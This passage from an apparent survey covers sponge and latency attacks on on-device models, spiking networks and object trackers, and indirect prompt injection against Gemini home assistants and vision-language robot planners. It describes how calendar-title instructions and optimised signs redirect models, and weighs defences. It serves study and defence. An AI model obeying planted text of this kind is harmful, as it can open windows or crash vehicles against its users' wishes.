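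The phones' power readings give a weaker result. During the main part of the test on the newer chip, the most strongly poisoned model drew 12% more power than the clean one but finished 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time gives only about 2% more energy, whereas the battery gauge implies 31%. A small effect on the newer phone is likely, but its size is uncertain because the gauge shows only whole percentages, the phone slows down when hot, and Google restricts access to more exact measurements.

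There is little other evidence from devices. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 17 studies of attacks on AI that runs on phones and other small devices, and the study above was the only one about availability. They list its result as "25% battery drain". That figure appears to come from a second model, whose battery use rose from 16% to 20% of a charge. This is a 25% relative increase, but only four percentage points of the battery's charge.

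In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned models that recognise a wearer's activity from accelerometer and gyroscope readings. Energy use and delay rose with the share of poisoned training samples. The researchers then pruned the models, removing the parameters or neurons that contribute least. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, pruning reduced the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times.

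The factor of 4 deserves caution because it was measured on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a wearable. Some energy readings were close to zero because the models used less energy than the measuring software could register, and dividing by such small readings can inflate the ratio. Ordinary graphics processors also generally don't skip zeros, so it is hard to see how activating inactive neurons could have quadrupled the energy. On a zero-skipping chip, a factor of 4 would require a clean energy ratio of 0.25 or less, far below any in Cinà and colleagues' tests. The finding that pruning reduces the waste is more believable than either number.

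### Spiking networks

Spiking networks take sparsity further because their neurons either send brief pulses, called spikes, or stay silent, and a silent neuron uses almost no energy. This suits always-on sensors such as event cameras, which report only changes in brightness. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, tested two attacks on three such networks. One computed separate changes for each input. The other combined every input with a single pattern, computed once in about a minute. The table gives the increase in synaptic operations, a measure that counts each spike once for every connection it travels along.

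| Task | Custom changes | Answers unchanged | Fixed pattern | Accuracy, clean and with fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 times | 99.5% | 1.19 times | 98.2%, 90.2% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 times | 99.9% | 1.24 times | 76.2%, 65.8% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60 times | 98.5% | 1.09 times | 86.7%, 81.1% |

The custom attack is hard to notice but impractical, because computing the changes for one gesture lasting a second and a half took about four minutes on a data-centre processor. The fixed pattern requires almost no further effort from the attacker once it is in place. A tampered sensor driver could add it, or perhaps a steady light in the camera's view, though neither has been demonstrated. However, it is easier to notice because accuracy drops by 6 to 10 percentage points.

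Raptis and Stratigopoulos converted operations to energy using the published figure for Intel's Loihi chip, 23.6 trillionths of a joule each. The fixed pattern added 0.8 millijoules per gesture, or about 7 watt-hours over a year at one gesture a second. They did not measure the chip, and their estimate leaves out the power it draws regardless of spikes. Including that power would shrink the factors by which the attacks increase energy use. Even within the simulation, the factor depends on what is counted. The custom attack on handwritten digits multiplied spikes by 1.87 but operations by only 1.50.

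### What the factor means for a battery

A device also uses energy for its sensor, clock and radio, so a sponge attack raises the device's total energy use by a smaller percentage than it raises the model's. For example, a hypothetical wearable with a 2,000 milliwatt-hour battery draws 8 mW for inference (running the model) and 12 mW for everything else, so it lasts 2,000 / 20 = 100 hours.

| Inference energy compared with normal | Total power | Battery life |
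|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 mW | 100 hours |
| 1.09 (fixed pattern, gestures) | 20.7 mW | 97 hours |
| 1.3 (wearable study, after pruning) | 22.4 mW | 89 hours |
| 1.57 (sponge poisoning, simulated chip) | 24.6 mW | 81 hours |
| 4 (wearable study, before pruning) | 44.0 mW | 45 hours |

If inference accounts for a share $f$ of normal energy use and an attack multiplies inference energy by $A$, the whole device uses $1+f(A-1)$ times its normal energy. Here $f$ is 0.4, so an attack that multiplies inference energy by 4 multiplies the device's total by 2.2. If a device spent 2 mW on inference and 18 mW on everything else, its battery would last 77 hours under the same attack. Gu and colleagues use the same formula for delays in a chain of processing steps.

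An attack's duration matters as much as its energy factor. An attacker who can quadruple inference energy for only one hour a day, perhaps while standing near the sensor, shortens the first device's life to about 95 hours. A poisoned model with a factor of 1.3 does more damage because its effect is continuous.

### Power, timing and activation monitoring

The most direct alarm monitors power consumption. If an attack quadruples the inference energy, the wearable's total consumption more than doubles, which any battery gauge will show within hours. If the attack raises inference energy by 30%, total consumption rises by 12%, an increase that cold weather, an ageing battery or a weak radio signal could also cause.

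The cumulative sum described for flow meters can detect such a rise. With the common settings, if the device's hourly average power normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 mW, an extra 2.4 mW triggers an alarm after about eight hours. One wearable gives a false alarm about once in 39 days at these settings, so 1,000 wearables give about 26 a day. The method also needs a baseline measured before the attack. If the model was already poisoned when the device was first switched on, the device's power consumption never changes and no alarm is triggered.

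Timing is easier to monitor because software can record how long each inference takes. It should reveal suppressed end markers and missed early exits, since both add whole steps. It is much less reliable for detecting lost sparsity. The poisoned model on the newer phone ran faster than the clean one, and the custom attack on spiking networks made two of the three networks reach their decisions sooner.

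To detect lost sparsity, the device can count active neurons, a method Gu and colleagues describe as a lightweight alarm. A chip that skips zeros already detects them, so counting them should add little work, but the maker has to give the operator access to the count. A plain image also produces few zeros, so a covered lens might cause a false alarm.

An operator can't tell from an alarm alone whether the inputs or the model caused it. To find out, the operator can run a stored set of normal inputs and compare the energy used with an earlier measurement. If energy use has risen, the model or the hardware has changed. If it hasn't, the new inputs are probably the cause. This works only if the earlier measurement was made when the model was known to be clean.

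### Cut-offs and what they cost

A cut-off on output length works even when the attack goes undetected. In the translation example, normal sentences produce 12 tokens, so a maximum of 500 lets an attacker force outputs about 42 times the normal length, while a maximum of 40 limits this to 3.3 times. The lower maximum will also cut off some long but genuine sentences. Telling a language model to be brief is no substitute, because the model may not follow the instruction and an attacker may be able to remove it.

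A token limit doesn't stop attacks that reduce sparsity, because they don't lengthen the output. The device could instead cap the average power it uses for inference, for example at 8 mW. The wearable's battery would then last its 100 hours under any attack. But if an attack quadrupled the energy per inference, the device could run the model only a quarter as often, so a fall detector that normally checks every second would check every four seconds. The attack would still degrade the service, but the operator could plan for the slower checks.

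Operators can force early-exit networks to stop at a fixed layer, but this gives worse answers on hard inputs. Training can also make the networks more resistant. One language model under attack ran for an average of 11.5 layers before it stopped. Retraining it on sentences with swapped or replaced words brought this down to just over 6, its normal level, but lowered its accuracy on normal text by 8 to 18 percentage points. Filtering images before they reach the network has milder drawbacks but is easier to defeat. In the GateDrain study, attackers who adapted to the filters defeated all twelve tested.

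### Pruning, repair and replacement

Pruning reduces how much computation an attacker can cause, and many developers of small devices prune their models anyway. Hasan and colleagues removed between 10% and 50% of the parameters or neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons reduced energy use and delay considerably, with similar accuracy. Heavier pruning lowered accuracy, especially when they removed neurons rather than individual parameters. But removing a parameter usually means setting it to zero, which saves energy only on hardware that can skip zeros.

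Pruning also lowers the energy use of clean models, so a fair test of whether it repairs a poisoned model compares that model with a clean one pruned in the same way. If a pruned poisoned model uses 1.3 times the energy of the original clean model, and a pruned clean model uses 0.8 times, the attack still raises energy use by a factor of 1.3 / 0.8, or about 1.6. SkipSponge's changes survived a standard form of pruning unless the defender specifically targeted the altered biases.

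Cinà and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models by continuing the training with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed, which rewards inactive neurons. The face model's energy ratio fell from 0.984 to 0.555, below that of the clean model, and its accuracy dropped by one percentage point. The traffic-sign model's ratio fell only from 0.956 to 0.912, and its accuracy dropped by three points. A successful repair took about as much computation as training a new model, and an owner who outsourced the training probably lacks the resources for that.

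Restoring an earlier clean version takes less work if the operator has one. A buyer without one can at least measure a model's energy use before accepting it, on the device that will run it, and compare the result with that of a model of the same design from another source. If the two differ greatly, the buyer would have reason to ask the supplier for an explanation before installing the model in thousands of sensors.

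## Attacks that slow object detection and tracking

Cameras in cars or above junctions rarely depend on small batteries, so a sponge attack harms these systems by slowing them down. At 30 pictures a second, the software has 33 milliseconds to process each picture before the next arrives. The detector's neural network takes about the same time for every picture, but the steps after it take longer when it detects more objects. An attacker can slow those steps by making the network detect thousands of objects that aren't there.

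### From boxes to tracks

A detector proposes thousands of boxes per picture, each with a position, a size and a confidence score. One van may get a dozen nearly identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates:

1. It discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, often 0.25.
2. It sorts the remaining boxes, called candidates, by confidence.
3. It keeps the top candidate, discards all others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next one left.

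The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total. Their overlap is 0.67, above a typical limit of 0.45, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) treats them as one object.

If no candidate boxes overlap, non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards none and has to compare every pair, which takes 5,050 comparisons for 101 boxes and about 180 million for 19,000. Attackers therefore compute a pattern that raises the confidence of boxes over empty road and shrinks them so that they don't overlap. *Phantom Sponges* (2022) did this with a single pattern that worked on many pictures. According to *Overload* (2023), researchers had paid little attention to NMS because they timed their models on clean pictures and powerful graphics processors (GPUs), where NMS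 takes negligible time. That time matters more on smaller devices. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reports that NMS time grows with the square of the number of boxes once that number passes a threshold, and that the device also has to move data between its GPU and its main processor.

The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links them from picture to picture so that the software can distinguish a parked van from one pulling out. The tracker predicts a new position for each object it already follows, called a track. It then compares each prediction with every new box and picks the best matches, so 20 tracks and 10 boxes need 200 comparisons.

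A tracker keeps a lost track, often for 30 frames, in case the object is only hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a bus. It keeps tracks of phantom objects created by an attack just as long. If 300 phantom boxes appeared in new places in every frame, up to 9,000 tracks could accumulate, and matching the next 300 boxes against them would take up to 2.7 million comparisons.

### Slack, tardiness and missed deadlines

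If the software must finish a picture by time $d$ and finishes at time $f$, its slack and tardiness are

$$S=d-f,\qquad \tau=\max(0,\,f-d).$$

With a deadline of 33 ms, a picture processed in 24 ms has 9 ms of slack. A picture processed in 41.4 ms has −8.4 ms of slack, or 8.4 ms of tardiness. The deadline-miss rate is the share of pictures that finish late.

In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how many percentage points an attack adds to the miss rate, since the normal rate is often close to zero. They also recommend reporting the longest run of misses, since a 10% miss rate could mean that one picture in ten is late or that no picture is on time for three seconds in every thirty.

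### Groundswell

In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi tested an attack called Groundswell on three versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. The attack's pattern leaves a horizontal strip across the middle of the image untouched and creates phantom objects above and below it. The middle 30% of their driving images contained over 71% of the objects, so phantoms placed this way interfere less with real detections. A wider strip hides the attack better but leaves less room for phantoms.

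| Detector and attack setting | Candidates | NMS time | Total time | Original detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, no attack | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s, strongest | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
| YOLOv5s, medium | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
| YOLOv5s, stealthiest | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
| YOLOv8s, no attack | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
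| YOLOv8s, strongest | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21.2% |
| YOLOv11s, no attack | 50 | 1.6 ms | 15.3 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv11s, strongest | 7,500 | 6.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 8.7% |

The strongest attack on YOLOv5s multiplied the number of candidate detections by 188, the time for non-maximum suppression (NMS) by 18 and the total time by 2.7. No single time limit fits every car, but Xia and colleagues use 30 ms for highly automated driving. Neither of the newer detectors exceeded that limit. YOLOv5s exceeded it, including on two other GPUs, but only at settings where it lost more than half of its original detections. A driver or operator would probably notice that the system was missing cars before they noticed the delay.

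The attacker also has to know the model. Xia and colleagues suggest delivering the pattern with a sticker on the lens or a projector, but they tested it only by altering image files. When they darkened the images moderately, the number of candidates fell from 15,505 to 6,132. A pattern trained for changing brightness still produced 9,555.

### The EVADE re-test

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four earlier NMS attacks, including *Phantom Sponges* and *Overload*. Their framework, EVADE, covered seven hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. They could not reproduce the claimed delays and call the attacks in their current form "just fantasy".

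According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, none of the four attacks transferred to another YOLO version, or even to another size of the same version. The two that use one fixed pattern for all pictures also failed on a different set of pictures, even when both sets showed traffic. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly which model a camera runs. Converting the model to another file format did not stop the attacks, and *Overload* still worked after the model was converted to use less precise numbers, a common step on small devices.

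Monteuuis and colleagues based their conclusion about hardware on a calculation. They timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes and compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 ms. YOLOv5 can pass at most about 25,000 boxes to NMS, and YOLOv8 about 8,000. On a GPU, NMS processes that many boxes in less than 100 ms. On an ordinary processor, it could take two seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed below 500 ms for YOLOv8.

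This is compatible with Groundswell, which EVADE did not test, because a total of 41.4 ms exceeds a 30 ms limit but is well within a 100 ms one. The calculation is good evidence that NMS attacks seldom matter on a GPU with a 100 ms limit, but it does not cover tighter deadlines.

EVADE's other main measure, the number of boxes that come out of NMS, is a poor indicator of delay. The standard YOLO software cuts the list to a maximum, 300 by default, after NMS finishes, so the count is at most 300 whether NMS processed 1,000 candidates or 20,000. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered the maximum to 10, the count under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8, but NMS did the same amount of work.

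Two of the tested defences act before the detector, so they probably do reduce that work. An image-cleaning model brought the count back to normal for all four attacks, and JPEG compression did so for three of the four on one detector. Neither defence was tested against an attacker who had adapted to it.

### SlowTrack

When a pipeline limits how many boxes leave NMS, an attacker can slow it more by overloading the tracker. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made phantom boxes appear in one part of the image just long enough for the tracker to accept them, then did the same in another part. It briefly brought the earlier phantoms back before the tracker would have deleted them, so the number of tracks kept growing.

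On average, the attack slowed tracking by a factor of 453.8 and the whole pipeline by 28.4. The figures differ because the detector's own work hardly changed. As with the wearable's battery, the relative increase in the total is that of the affected step times its normal share, $f$. Treated as one run, the two figures give

$$f\approx\frac{28.4}{453.8}\approx 0.06,$$

so tracking would normally have taken about 6% of the time.

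Both values are averages over 24 combinations of tracker, video dataset and GPU, so no single run had both. The implied share ranges from 2% to 44% across the individual combinations. Three of them, all with the tracker FairMOT, had tracking increases of more than 1,500. Without those three, the averages are 210 and 26.5, and the implied share is about 13%. With SORT, a simple and common tracker, one GPU needed about 21 ms per picture normally and 1,082 ms under attack, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 15 metres.

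The attack slowed tracking less in a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that the attack increased the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms, a factor of 43. Ma and colleagues had measured slowdowns by factors of 169 to 204 with the same tracker on desktop GPUs. The attack also reduced a standard tracking accuracy score from 57.19 to 1.08.

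To study crashes, Ma and colleagues added the delays to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. They tested two scenarios, a car changing lanes and a junction with stop signs, with ten runs for each tracker. The car never crashed without an attack, but it crashed in 95% of runs with SlowTrack's delays and in about 30% with delays from two older attacks.

These rates show that long delays can cause crashes in that software, but longer delays did not always cause more crashes. An older attack delayed the tracker BoT-SORT by about 2.5 seconds and caused crashes in 40% to 50% of runs. SlowTrack delayed the tracker ByteTrack by about 0.6 seconds and caused crashes in 80% to 90% of runs. Ma and colleagues do not explain this difference, and they leave open whether the attack works in the physical world.

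*SlowPerception* (2024) projected patterns into driving scenes and filmed them from the position of a moving car. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks, somewhat less than in purely digital tests. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, also used projected light, and the survey gives its longest delay as 8.1 seconds. EVADE left this attack out because the attack's code was not public, although Monteuuis had helped to develop the attack. A projector has to stay near the road and keep shining, so a police patrol can find it more easily than a sticker.

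### Detectors without duplicate removal

Some newer detectors learn to produce one box per object, so they don't need NMS. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin. Detection time stayed within 1% of what it was before the attack, but the detectors still passed the phantom boxes to the tracker.

The attack used a fixed pattern for each detector. In the main test, it changed each pixel's colour values by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people can hardly see. A stress test allowed 32 steps. The table gives the typical combined time for detection and tracking, relative to normal, and the share of pictures that missed a 33 ms deadline.

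| Detector and tracker | Time, 8 steps | Missed, 8 steps | Time, 32 steps | Missed, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18 times | 0% | 3.10 times | 0% |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09 times | 0% | 1.90 times | 26% |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11 times | 0% | 13.54 times | 100% |
| RT-DETR, BoT-SORT with motion correction | 1.06 times | 85% | 1.76 times | 100% |

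The combination in the last row missed more deadlines with a 6% slowdown than the one in the first row did with a slowdown by a factor of 6.90. BoT-SORT's correction for camera movement takes so long that the combination in the last row missed 70% of its deadlines even under the weakest attack tested, which added only about 1% to its time. It would need a faster computer even without an attack.

Crowded scenes made the attack stronger. In one set of dense street pictures, RT-DETR's boxes rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per picture and tracking took 2.2 times as long, though total processing time rose by only 22%. In three other measurements of RT-DETR with ByteTrack at the same setting, total time rose by 5% to 9%, so small differences between detector and tracker combinations mean little. The attacker had to know the detector and alter pixels after the camera took the picture, for example through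 a tampered camera driver.

### Limits before and after a step

Operators can also cap the work in a camera pipeline, but the cap has to come before the slow step. If NMS accepts only the 1,000 most confident candidates, it compares at most about half a million pairs. The survey by Gu and colleagues calls this an admission cap. An emission cap limits the results that leave a step. YOLO's maximum of 300 boxes is an emission cap, and it applies only after NMS has finished its work.

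The same maximum gives the tracker only partial protection, because it limits the new boxes in each picture but not the tracks left over from earlier pictures. The SlowTrack attack still worked when the detector could pass on at most 500 boxes.

TrackShield, a defence that the survey describes, therefore limits both tracks and boxes inside the tracker before the comparisons begin. These limits alone cut SlowTrack's tracking time on the Jetson from 139.90 to 12.62 ms. TrackShield also monitors the number of tracks and deletes likely phantoms when that number looks abnormal, which reduced the time to 6.27 ms. The share of pictures that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. The deletion needs careful adjustment, because a cautious setting lowered tracking accuracy on normal video by about one point, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.19 to 14.70. Even a good setting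 limits only the delay, and the tracks remain unreliable while the attack lasts.

Any cap on the number of boxes can remove real objects in a crowded street. In the TrackFlood tests, RT-DETR normally reported about 23 objects per picture. A cap of 40 boxes kept 97% of them, but the attack still added 7% to the total time, compared with 8% without a cap. A cap of 10 reduced the added time to 1% but kept only 42% of the objects. That loss would not be worthwhile at this attack strength, because the uncapped system had missed no deadlines. An attacker who knows the cap could also give the phantoms higher confidence than the pedestrians, so that the cap discards the pedestrians and the slowdown attack becomes a hiding attack.

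Operators should cap the number of objects the software lists, based on the busiest scenes their cameras record, such as the end of a football match. They should also check that the computer can process that many objects in time. If it can't, the system will fail in those scenes even without an attack. When the cap is reached, the software should report that the list is incomplete, so that a planner or guard doesn't assume a space is empty because the people in it aren't listed.

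Training a detector on attacked images can reduce the number of phantom objects it detects. According to the survey, *Can't Slow me Down* used this method to raise an attacked detector's speed from 13 to 43 images a second on a small Jetson computer.

### When a slow model becomes a failed service

Suppose a pipeline normally takes time $T$ per picture and has a deadline $D$. If its steps run one after another and an attack slows one of them by a factor $A$, the pipeline misses the deadline only if

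$$A>1+\frac{D/T-1}{f}.$$

With $T=20$ ms and $D=33$ ms, an attack on a tracker that takes 6% of the processing time has to slow it by a factor of nearly 12. If tracking takes 44% of the time, as in the most exposed SlowTrack combination, a factor of 2.5 is enough. Many systems track objects in one frame while they detect objects in the next. In these systems, slowing the tracker delays each result, but it lowers the frame rate only once tracking takes longer than detection.

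The deadline for detection results depends on the service. A traffic signal that makes a new plan every five seconds can use a vehicle count that is one second late, but a car about to brake for a pedestrian needs the result sooner.

Missed deadlines can also add up. If pictures arrive every 33.3 ms and each takes 41.4 ms to process, a system that processes all of them in order falls 2.4 seconds behind within ten seconds. If it skips to the newest picture, it handles about 24 a second and the delay stops growing. Skipping is safer for driving, but a system that counts vehicles or looks for a brief event may miss something in the skipped pictures. Phantom tracks can also create a backlog. If the tracker has a memory of 30 pictures, these tracks can remain for a second after the attack ends, and longer if the system is still running slowly.

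The harm from a late result depends on how the software handles it. Software that acts on old positions may drive into a car that has since moved. Software that discards late results and stops will probably avoid the crash but block the lane. An attacker who only wants a traffic jam succeeds either way. At a junction, the controller can switch to wire loops or a fixed timetable after several late results in a row, and staff can check the live video. If the video shows a few vehicles but the log contains 1,700 tracks, that would suggest an attack or a software fault rather than heavy traffic.

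## Home assistants and robots redirected by planted text

An attacker has to compute a pattern for a specific detector to flood it with phantom objects, but one ordinary sentence may make an assistant built on a large language model (LLM) do something its user never asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection, after the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email, a calendar entry or a printed sign, instead of talking to the assistant directly.

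### Why a model can take data for an instruction

An LLM receives all its input as one sequence of tokens. When a user asks what is on their calendar today, the software joins the developer's instructions, the question and the calendar entries, and the model continues the sequence. The developer can mark the entries as data, but the markers are tokens too, so an attacker can imitate them, and training has made the model likely to carry out a request wherever it appears. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, Schneier (2025) argues that these systems cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, so nobody can block the whole class of attacks.

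Unlike a printed patch, planted text exploits an ability the developer wanted the model to have, so an attacker can write it by hand. The text can take effect in the model's first answer after reading it. Its effect ends with the conversation unless the assistant has saved the text in long-term memory.

### From a calendar invitation to an open window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used this weakness to operate home devices through Gemini, Google's assistant. Gemini's orchestrator model plans how to meet a request and calls specialised agents. The calendar agent reads appointments, and the Google Home agent controls connected appliances.

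An attacker who has the victim's email address sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions. With permissive calendar settings, the event appears even if the victim never accepts it. When the victim asks Gemini about the week's events, the calendar agent returns the titles, including the planted one, and they become part of the conversation.

Under Google's existing restrictions, only the orchestrator could start an agent, and calendar text could not trigger the home agent immediately. The researchers got around this by writing the instruction to take effect after the user's next ordinary reply. When the victim said thanks, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. Few victims would connect an opening window with a meeting title from a minute earlier.

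The researchers filmed these attacks against their own accounts. They give no success rates, so the films show that the attacks were possible in early 2025 but not how reliably they worked.

### How the researchers rated the risks

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attacks with a method adapted from a car security standard. An attack's impact is the worst of its scores for money, daily life, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six other scores, each from 0 to 3. The home attacks score 3 on three of these because they use ordinary equipment, are possible at any time and take less than a day to prepare. They score 2 on the other three, which cover the skill required, the need for the victim's address and the reliance on a common user action. Their average is 2.5, above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

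Opening the windows was rated a critical risk because an intruder could photograph the resident or climb in. Threats involving the boiler and the lights were rated high. The abstract gives the share of threats rated high or critical as 73%, but the ratings listed in the text give 10 of 14, or 71%. Counting the two versions of one attack separately would give 11 of 15, which may explain the difference.

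The researchers also estimated the risk with five defences in place. The average likelihood score falls to 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". This lowers the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. The estimate assumes that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors, inside knowledge and months of work. If an ordinary phone were enough, the average would be 1.5 and the risk for the windows would be high again.

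### What Google changed, and what still got through

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google extended its user confirmation requests to device control and actions that cross between applications. It also improved its removal of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out planted instructions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists two further layers: reminding the model to stick to the user's task and notifying users of blocked attacks. Google reran the original attacks and many variations but published no success rates.

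SafeBreach, the security company that employs Yair, published a follow-up, *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). The old delayed instruction now failed in every attempt. But a planted message could still make Gemini treat a user's "yes" as consent to an action in the home when the user thought they were answering a harmless question. The message could arrive through any app that sends notifications to the phone.

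SafeBreach found this by trial and error and reported it on 17 August 2025, about seven weeks after Google sent the researchers its statement on the first attacks. The assumption that a bypass would take months and a cluster of processors now looks too optimistic, although the five defences in the earlier estimate did not exactly match Google's. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped the new attacks.

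### Written signs for drones and cars

Robots can read planted text through their cameras. Some experimental drones and vehicles choose their next action using a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that change this choice. Simply holding up a sign often failed, so they used a program to search ten candidate wordings and many colours for the combination that worked best across a set of images. The attacker must know the vehicle's task and the developer's instructions to the model, and be able to query the model, but doesn't need its parameters.

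The researchers tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and InternVL2.5, a smaller open one. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three rows, the researchers digitally added the signs to images they had not used when designing the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
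| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car at a crossing or in traffic | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robotic car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robotic car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the images used to design the signs, GPT-4o's rates were 72.8%, 92.0% and 81.8% for the three tasks. (The paper's introduction gives 95.5% for the police car, which doesn't match its results.) InternVL2.5 often made the wrong choice without any sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points in the driving task.

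The robotic car was a small test vehicle with another parked in front of it, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers scored the model's commands for photographs taken from the car, so the last two rows measure decisions, not crashes. In simulated drone flights run through to landing, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

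The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, badly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded in 6% of cases, well-chosen words in plain colours in 26%, and the full method in 73%. In the police-car task, well-chosen words alone succeeded in 87% of cases. GPT-4o's explanations show how the signs worked. In one case, the model chose to go ahead even though its explanation included the risk that the robotic car could hit something. The explanation cited the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe.

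In a later test, *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed plain, unoptimised printed notes on a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables. Some notes posed as system updates or safety rules. The arm never moved, but the model's plan matched the note's aim in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The 5,670 trials are ten repeats of 567 combinations, with the models' randomness turned down, so they provide less independent evidence than the total suggests.

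### Keeping data apart from instructions

Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in outside text. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 simulated attacks on software agents. Stricter instructions were the best single defence in these tests, though their effect on the agents' usefulness varied by model. More capable models weren't necessarily more resistant, and models rarely refused outright. Filters built for chat worked poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings.

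Any defence also has to withstand attackers who study it. SecurityWeek reported that attacks adapted to Gemini 2.0's defences did better in 16 of 24 cases, after which Google trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection cannot be solved once and then set aside.

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defenses for the robot arm: telling the model to ignore text in the scene, having it double-check its plan, and masking all text in the picture. Each substantially reduced successful attacks, but a robot that ignores text may fail at tasks that require reading labels. Burbano and colleagues make a similar objection for public streets, where a vehicle may have to obey a road worker's handwritten sign. Unlike a household, a city can't list everyone whose commands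 count.

A stricter design would keep outside text away from any model that can operate devices. In Gemini, the calendar agent already kept its working data private, but the attack passed through the agent's output. Ordinary software could read the event titles aloud without returning them to the orchestrator. This would make the assistant less useful, because it could no longer answer questions such as which meeting to move.

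### Limiting what the assistant may operate

Permissions enforced by ordinary software limit the damage even if the model follows the planted text. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that can use only functions its developers wrote by hand. The user can withdraw access immediately, and the test home contained no critical devices.

Permissions can also apply to single actions rather than whole devices. An assistant allowed to close windows but not open them is almost as convenient, and this restriction would remove the only home action that Nassi and colleagues rated critical. A one-hour limit on the boiler would cap the harm from a false command. The researchers advise users to switch off functions they don't need, but don't want safety to depend on this because most users aren't security experts.

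A distance sensor that could trigger the brakes would have stopped the small car before it reached the obstacle, regardless of the text on the sign. Such a sensor can't detect that a drone is following the wrong car, so the drone's operator needs another check, such as reading the number plate.

### Asking the user first

Confirmation works only if the user reads the request. Suppose planted text makes an assistant request a physical action in 30% of attempts. If the user approves nine out of ten requests by habit, having to answer every request lowers the attack's success rate only from 30% to 27%. None of these studies measured how often people approve requests without reading them.

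A user is probably more likely to notice a strange question if the assistant asks fewer of them. An assistant that asks before 20 actions a day asks 7,300 questions a year, but that might fall to 50 if it asked only before physical actions that are hard to reverse and that follow outside text.

Current models don't reliably choose when to ask the user. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 short scenes in a home. Fourteen of them, such as one with speech from a television, called for no action. One model that processed sound and video asked the user in 82% to 100% of the scenes, depending on its setup. Its decision changed between repeated runs in 16 of the 17 scenes, so its questions did not reflect a stable judgement of risk. A model that used only video acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 scenes, but it also failed to act in all three that required it,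 including a real fall, after which a person may not be able to answer a question.

The SafeBreach attack also suggests that fixed software, not the model, should write the confirmation question, name the device and the action in it, and accept only a reply to that question. Gavish describes a central policy engine that already controls Google's confirmations and its rules on combining tools, and engineers can change these settings faster than they can retrain a model.

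Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button and a way to undo each action. They left the countdown out of their risk estimate because it relies on the user. Undoing an action can close a window that an attack opened, but it doesn't help if a burglar is already inside.

### Tracing an action to a text

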